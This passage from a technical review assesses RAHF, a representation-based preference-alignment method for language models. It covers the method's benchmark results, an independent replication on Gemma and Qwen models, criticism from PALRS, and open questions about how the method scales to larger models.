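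The likely reason is that most of the six benchmarks ask the model to choose among fixed options, which it can do well even if its own writing has deteriorated. TruthfulQA scores rose with α in both versions. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is the only one of the six that requires the model to write out a solution. RAHF-Dual's score on it fell from 15.16 at α = 5 to 9.25 at α = 10, but RAHF-SCIT's rose slightly, from 16.60 to 17.13, so difficulty in writing cannot fully explain the results.

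The same value of α can change the model by different amounts in RAHF-SCIT and RAHF-Dual, because the size of the change also depends on how far apart the teachers are and how long the adapter trains. In the last stage, RAHF-SCIT used a learning rate about 33 times RAHF-Dual's and a fifth as many steps.

### Results on Mistral-7B and Toxigen

Mistral-7B provides the best evidence that RAHF's success does not depend on one model. Liu and colleagues kept the same experimental setup and got these results:

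| Method | AlpacaEval (% wins) | MT-Bench, first turn | MT-Bench, second turn | MT-Bench (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAHF-Dual | 94.19 | 6.04 | 6.08 | 6.06 |
| DPO | 91.63 | 5.54 | 4.81 | 5.18 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred answers | 87.24 | 5.44 | 4.83 | 5.14 |

The AlpacaEval lead over DPO is about two standard errors, assuming the two scores are independent, so it is probably real. The MT-Bench lead is much larger than the 0.06 points on LLaMA-2-7B, but on Mistral DPO barely improved on plain fine-tuning, which suggests DPO may have been poorly tuned for that model. Liu and colleagues did not repeat the tests of α and the layers on Mistral, and they report no Mistral result for RAHF-SCIT, the version that did better on AlpacaEval with LLaMA-2.

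Liu and colleagues also tested the LLaMA-2 models on Toxigen, a dataset of harmless and subtly hateful sentences. RAHF-SCIT classified 67.45% correctly, DPO 59.26% and RAHF-Dual 50.85%. Guessing would get 50% if the two kinds of sentence were equally common. They conclude that RAHF did not harm the model's safety and that RAHF-SCIT significantly improved its ability to identify harmful statements. The scores fit the second conclusion but do not establish the first, because Toxigen tests whether a model recognizes harmful text, and a model that does can still write such text when asked. The results also lack a score for the base model, so they cannot show whether RAHF-Dual did better or worse than it.

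### Do the known problems with steering apply to RAHF?

Much of the research on controlling models through their hidden states concerns fixed steering vectors, and researchers have become less optimistic about this approach. Wehner and colleagues report that small changes in settings often cause large drops in performance, that some concepts cannot be steered at all, and that even a successful method can push some inputs the wrong way. RAHF is clearly sensitive to its settings too. Liu and colleagues report average results, so it is unknown whether RAHF also pushes some inputs the wrong way. They deserve credit for publishing the settings that worked badly, since Wehner and colleagues find that researchers who propose new methods rarely show where those methods fail.

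RAHF should suffer less from the weaknesses of steering along a single direction, because it is not tied to one. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) tested fixed vectors on 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour, using the chat version of LLaMA-2-7B. Steering was less reliable when the differences between the training examples pointed in different directions, and Braun concluded that a single direction is often too simple to represent a behaviour. RAHF's flexibility is still limited, because an adapter of rank 8 can change the output of each matrix in at most eight independent directions and has to serve every kind of question.

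Another problem with averaging hidden states probably does affect RAHF. In *Steering by Influence*, Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) point out that these averages pick up noise and unrelated concepts, and that a few tokens dominate them. RAHF takes no explicit average, but Liu and colleagues describe its loss as mean squared error, so at the start of training a token whose difference is three times as large as another's contributes nine times as much to the loss. If some tokens have large differences for reasons unrelated to preference, much of the adapter's capacity will go to fitting them.

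The choice of teacher matters too. *SteerCheck* (2026) cites evidence that changing only the source of the activations can change whether steering succeeds. In RAHF that source is the teacher, and RAHF-SCIT and RAHF-Dual, which use different teachers, differed widely on Toxigen and at the late layers.

Steering vectors often work less well on unfamiliar inputs. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that their effect varies between prompt templates and datasets and can weaken when the inputs change. RAHF's trained weights may generalize better than a fixed vector, but there is little evidence either way. The closest thing to a test is the second turn of MT-Bench, because RAHF was trained only on single-turn dialogues. On LLaMA-2-7B, RAHF-Dual narrowly beat DPO on that turn (5.28 to 5.21), while RAHF-SCIT lost to it (5.09). On Mistral-7B, RAHF-Dual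 beat DPO easily. Liu and colleagues did not test changes to the system prompt, which Wehner and colleagues single out as a cause of failure.

Steering can also damage a model's other abilities, especially at high strengths. Only 35% of the papers in Wehner and colleagues' survey report such effects. Liu and colleagues measured them. At α = 5, both versions of RAHF kept or improved the base model's average on the six benchmarks, but at α = 10 RAHF-Dual's score on GSM8K fell. A developer can turn a steering vector down while the model is running, but changing α in RAHF means training the last stage again. Scaling the finished adapter instead, by using W₀ + sBA with s below 1, would take little compute, but Liu and colleagues did not try it.

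It is also unclear how well RAHF works on long answers. Wehner and colleagues found little evidence that these methods can control long texts, and some evidence that directions learned from short answers fail on long ones. Answers in UltraFeedback average 305 tokens, so RAHF-Dual's 64-token limit covers about a fifth of a typical answer. Its good AlpacaEval score suggests that a better opening can improve what follows, or that the learned shift carries over to later tokens. Comparing the quality of short and long answers would show how far into an answer the effect lasts.

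## How have other researchers received RAHF, and does the approach work on larger models?

The most informative outside test of RAHF, in *DSPA* (Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), gave mixed results on three newer models. RAHF had the best AlpacaEval score on all three, but it lowered the MT-Bench score of one model and weakened the general abilities of two. The largest model has 9 billion parameters, only slightly more than the 7 billion in the original experiments, so it is still unknown whether RAHF works on much larger models.

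### From first version to conference paper

Liu and colleagues posted the first version of the paper on 26 December 2023 and revised it on 2 and 3 July 2024. It appeared as a long paper at the main ACL conference in Bangkok that August. The July revision was nearly a new set of experiments, with a different base model, different preference data and new benchmarks. It also added Mistral-7B and the tests of α and the target layers, so most of the evidence for RAHF dates from this revision.

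Liu and colleagues published their code and asked a colleague who did not know the method to install and run it. They report that the results were "almost identical" to their own. This suggests that the code reproduces their results, but it does not show that someone could rebuild RAHF from the paper, which gives two different accounts of the loss for RAHF-SCIT. The test also does not show that RAHF works with other models or data.

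Some later papers mention RAHF only in passing; *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment from the Perspective of Reward Design* (2025), for example, lists it among its references. In their survey of representation engineering, Wehner and colleagues chose eight methods as prototypes for the field, with BiPO (2024) rather than RAHF as the one for learning preferences. BiPO trains a single steering vector on preference pairs. Adding the vector to the hidden states should make the preferred answer more likely relative to the dispreferred one, and subtracting it should do the reverse. A user can therefore remove or reverse a BiPO vector, whereas RAHF produces a retrained model.

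### The criticism from PALRS

La Cava and Tagarelli (2025), in *Toward Preference-Aligned Large Language Models via Residual-Based Model Steering*, discuss RAHF at more length. They call their method, PALRS, the "first study to leverage residual stream directions for preference alignment". (The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output. RAHF calls its value at a given layer the hidden state.) Yet they also describe RAHF as a related effort that differs from PALRS because it needs training and works through an adapter instead of intervening while the model answers. Their claim to be first holds only for methods that need no training, since RE-Control was already editing hidden states during generation in 2024 with the help of a trained value function.

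PALRS starts from 100 preference pairs. La Cava and Tagarelli run the preferred and dispreferred answers through the model, without the questions, and average the hidden states of each group at a chosen layer and token position. Subtracting the averages gives a direction:

r = μ(preferred) − μ(dispreferred)

They compute r for many layers and positions and keep the r with the largest dot product with the average preferred state. They then rescale it to the length of that average state and add α times the rescaled r to the hidden state of every token the model generates. With α = 0.2, the shift is a fifth as long as the average preferred state.

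Unlike RAHF, which compares one text under two conditions, PALRS compares two different texts. Averaging removes random differences in wording, but if preferred answers tend to be longer or more formal, the direction PALRS finds will also include those differences.

La Cava and Tagarelli tested PALRS on five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using one set of pairs for mathematics and another for programming. Scores rose by an average of about 14% in relative terms on GSM8K and about 22% on HumanEval, a programming test. On Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the GSM8K score went from 0.72 to 0.82 and the HumanEval score from 0.78 to 0.80. Performance on five general benchmarks mostly changed little, although Llama 3B lost about 3% on average after steering for mathematics.

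These gains are probably overstated. The GSM8K scores come from a reduced version of the benchmark with 100 problems, so even the ten-point gain on Llama 8B is less than two standard errors. La Cava and Tagarelli also report the best result of a grid search over the sample of pairs, the layer, the token position and α, and they don't describe using a separate set of problems to choose these settings.

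They also found that PALRS beat DPO on every model, by 2.6% to 20.5% on GSM8K, and took about a tenth of the time. But they gave DPO the same 100 pairs, enough for only about 38 model updates at their settings. DPO normally trains on thousands of pairs, so the result compares the methods when they have very little data.

La Cava and Tagarelli write that RAHF has "more limited steering effects" than PALRS, but they never ran RAHF. Published scores allow only a loose comparison, because the RAHF models learned from general preference data, whereas the PALRS direction for GSM8K came from pairs about mathematics. RAHF-SCIT raised LLaMA-2-7B's GSM8K score from 14.94 to 16.60, a relative gain of 11%, and RAHF-Dual raised it by 1.5%. The criticism may be right for specialized tasks, but nobody has shown that PALRS improves general answer quality, which is RAHF's goal.

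### An independent test on three models

Wedgwood and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, compared RAHF-SCIT with their own method, DSPA, which relies on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. DSPA uses preference pairs to record which features are more common in dispreferred answers, depending on what the prompt is about. When the model answers a new prompt, DSPA weakens the features linked to dispreferred answers for similar prompts, but only at tokens where those features are active. It doesn't change the model's weights.

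Wedgwood and colleagues followed the original RAHF experiments in several ways. They fine-tuned their base models on Anthropic's dialogues, took preference pairs from the cleaned edition of UltraFeedback, and used α = 5 and an adapter of rank 8. The main difference is that they gave every method only 250 pairs. They used GPT-4o to score MT-Bench and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to score AlpacaEval, so their results are not comparable with those in the RAHF paper.

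| Method | Gemma-2-2B, MT-Bench | Gemma-2-2B, AlpacaEval (%) | Gemma-2-9B, MT-Bench | Gemma-2-9B, AlpacaEval (%) | Qwen3-8B, MT-Bench | Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.91 | 17.54 | 4.39 | 21.12 | 4.12 | 13.47 |
| RAHF-SCIT | 3.71 | 19.13 | 4.63 | 22.64 | 4.52 | 23.48 |
| DPO | 3.91 | 15.42 | 4.10 | 16.52 | 4.34 | 16.84 |
| Fixed steering | 3.97 | 15.80 | 4.47 | 20.62 | 4.51 | 14.34 |
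| DSPA | 3.95 | 16.81 | 4.82 | 21.27 | 4.69 | 18.20 |

RAHF's lead over DPO on AlpacaEval carried over to new models. It was 3.7 points on Gemma-2-2B, 6.1 on Gemma-2-9B and 6.6 on Qwen3-8B, or roughly two, three and three standard errors if the scores are independent. A model from a company other than OpenAI judged the responses, which makes it less likely that RAHF wins by exploiting GPT-4's preferences.

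RAHF's gain over the base model, though, is convincing only on Qwen3-8B, where it was 10 points. The gains of about 1.5 points on the two Gemma models could be due to chance. On Gemma-2-9B, just putting instructions in front of the prompt scored 22.51%, almost the same as RAHF.

DPO was also a weak baseline. Wedgwood and colleagues acknowledge that they tuned it only lightly, and even when they trained it on all 61,000 pairs, it lowered both Gemma models' AlpacaEval scores. Still, on Qwen3-8B, DPO with the full data reached 24.60%, and RAHF, using 250 pairs, came within about a point of that.

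RAHF did less well on MT-Bench. On Gemma-2-2B it had the lowest score, below even the base model's, and on Qwen3-8B it was level with fixed steering, although Wedgwood and colleagues write that both DSPA and RAHF-SCIT outperformed DPO and fixed steering with limited data. DPO with the full data beat RAHF with 250 pairs on all three models, by 0.4 to 1.0 points.

The test also casts doubt on the finding that RAHF leaves a model's other abilities intact. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, RAHF lowered Gemma-2-2B's score from 74.2 to 68.8 and Gemma-2-9B's from 77.4 to 73.6. Both models also lost one to two points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. None of the other methods in the table caused losses like these. Qwen3-8B's scores did not drop, and neither did LLaMA-2-7B's in the original experiments.

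Qwen3-8B's score on TruthfulQA rose from 40.9 to 48.2. This eases the concern that RAHF's original gain on TruthfulQA came from training on the test's questions. Even if the cleaned dataset still included all 817 questions, a random sample of 250 pairs would contain only about three, which is unlikely to explain a seven-point rise. However, the two Gemma models showed no similar gain.

### Was it a fair test of RAHF?

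The choice of layers may have hurt RAHF's performance on Gemma-2-9B. Wedgwood and colleagues tried to pick layers like those in the original paper and used every second layer from 10 to 18. But Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers and LLaMA-2-7B has 32, so layers 10 to 20 in LLaMA-2-7B correspond to about 13 to 26 in Gemma-2-9B. The intervention therefore came earlier in the network, and RAHF-SCIT had done much worse with early layers in the original experiments.

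It is also unclear how long Wedgwood and colleagues trained RAHF. They shortened the last stage in proportion to the amount of data, and the formula in their cost estimate gives 0.02 steps per pair. For 250 pairs, that is 5 steps and 320 examples, compared with the 500 steps and 8,000 examples that Liu and colleagues used. For the teacher, Wedgwood and colleagues list 64 passes over the data in their table of settings but assume two in their cost estimate. With 64 passes, the teacher could easily have memorized the 250 pairs, which might explain some of the damage to general abilities.

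RAHF seems to need more data than DSPA. When Wedgwood and colleagues cut the data to 100 pairs on Gemma-2-2B, DSPA's MT-Bench score held steady and RAHF-SCIT's fell sharply. This makes sense because DSPA only averages how often features occur, whereas RAHF must train a teacher to distinguish good answers from bad ones.

The same experiments provide the computing requirements that Liu and colleagues did not report. On Gemma-2-9B and a single Nvidia H200 chip, RAHF-SCIT took 8 hours 50 minutes and up to 140.8 GB of memory, while DSPA took 46 minutes and 33.1 GB. RAHF-SCIT needs an estimated 4.47 times as much computation as DSPA, and DPO an estimated 3.2 times as much. That puts RAHF-SCIT at about 1.4 times DPO's computation, though this ratio is rough because the estimate assumes longer texts for DPO but more passes over the data for RAHF. Training the teacher accounts for about 82% of RAHF's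 total computation, so efforts to reduce that total should start there.

Wedgwood and colleagues claim in a conference abstract that DSPA "can rival the two-stage RAHF-SCIT pipeline" with less compute. They evidently regard RAHF as a strong method whose main drawback is the compute it requires.

### What happens with larger models?

Within the Gemma family, RAHF lowered the 2-billion-parameter model's MT-Bench score by 0.20 but raised the 9-billion-parameter model's by 0.24. The loss on HellaSwag was also smaller for the larger model, at 3.8 points compared with 5.4, while both models gained about 1.5 points on AlpacaEval. These results are mildly encouraging, but two models are too few to establish a trend. Qwen3-8B is slightly smaller than Gemma-2-9B and gained far more on AlpacaEval, so the model family may matter more than size in this range.

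The PALRS results show no clear trend with model size either. La Cava and Tagarelli note that smaller Llama models made larger relative gains, partly because they started from lower scores. In absolute terms, the gain on GSM8K grew with size, from 7 points at 1 billion parameters to 8 at 3 billion and 10 at 8 billion. On HumanEval, the gain for the same three models shrank from 10 points to 7 and then 2. La Cava and Tagarelli say that the method still needs testing on larger and proprietary models.

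RePS (2025) trains steering interventions with a preference-based objective and tests them on Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They came closer to the performance of prompting than earlier steering methods did, but did not surpass it. This suggests that changing a model through its hidden states can work at 27 billion parameters. But RePS steers one concept at a time, such as making a model bring up a particular subject, and an answer can express a concept well and still be bad.

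Whether broad preferences are as easy to steer depends partly on how complicated they are inside the model. Lee and In found that human preferences concentrate in few dimensions, which helps RAHF because its rank-8 adapter can make only a limited range of changes. Larger models may also represent concepts more cleanly, which would sharpen the contrast that the teachers pass on.

A change confined to a few dimensions can still vary from prompt to prompt. In the experiments with the full dataset, Wedgwood and colleagues also edited the same set of features for every prompt, and this lowered MT-Bench and AlpacaEval scores on all three models. On Qwen3-8B, the MT-Bench score fell from 4.12 to 3.24, while DSPA, which chooses the features to suit the prompt, raised it to 4.86. This result counts more against PALRS than against RAHF, because RAHF's adapter can respond differently to different inputs.

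Wedgwood and colleagues examined the 50 features that DSPA would most often weaken and the 50 it would most often strengthen. A language model sorted them into categories, without a systematic human check. It classed 34 of the first group and 28 of the second as features that manage the conversation, such as polite openings and requests for clarification, compared with 15 of 50 random features. Only one feature was directly about safety. RAHF learns from the same preference dataset as DSPA, so much of what it learns may also be conversational manner. A larger model that already handles conversation well would gain less from that, and its developers would care more about whether its answers are correct and safe.

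A larger model would also need a new search for good settings. The best α for PALRS ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 across the five models and did not rise or fall steadily with size. RAHF requires more training for each new value tried, so on a model with hundreds of billions of parameters the search could take more compute than the final training run.

RAHF also requires access to a model's weights and hidden states, so outsiders cannot apply it to a closed model. The companies that build the largest models have this access, and some of their researchers study representations for other purposes. Persona vectors, which researchers working with Anthropic introduced in 2025, are directions in a model's hidden states that correspond to character traits. Developers can use them to monitor a model by measuring how strongly a trait is present, to diagnose it by strengthening the trait and watching what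 changes, or to keep an unwanted trait from developing by steering along these directions during training. These uses supplement preference training. RAHF is more ambitious because it would use the representations to supply the training signal for good answers in general.
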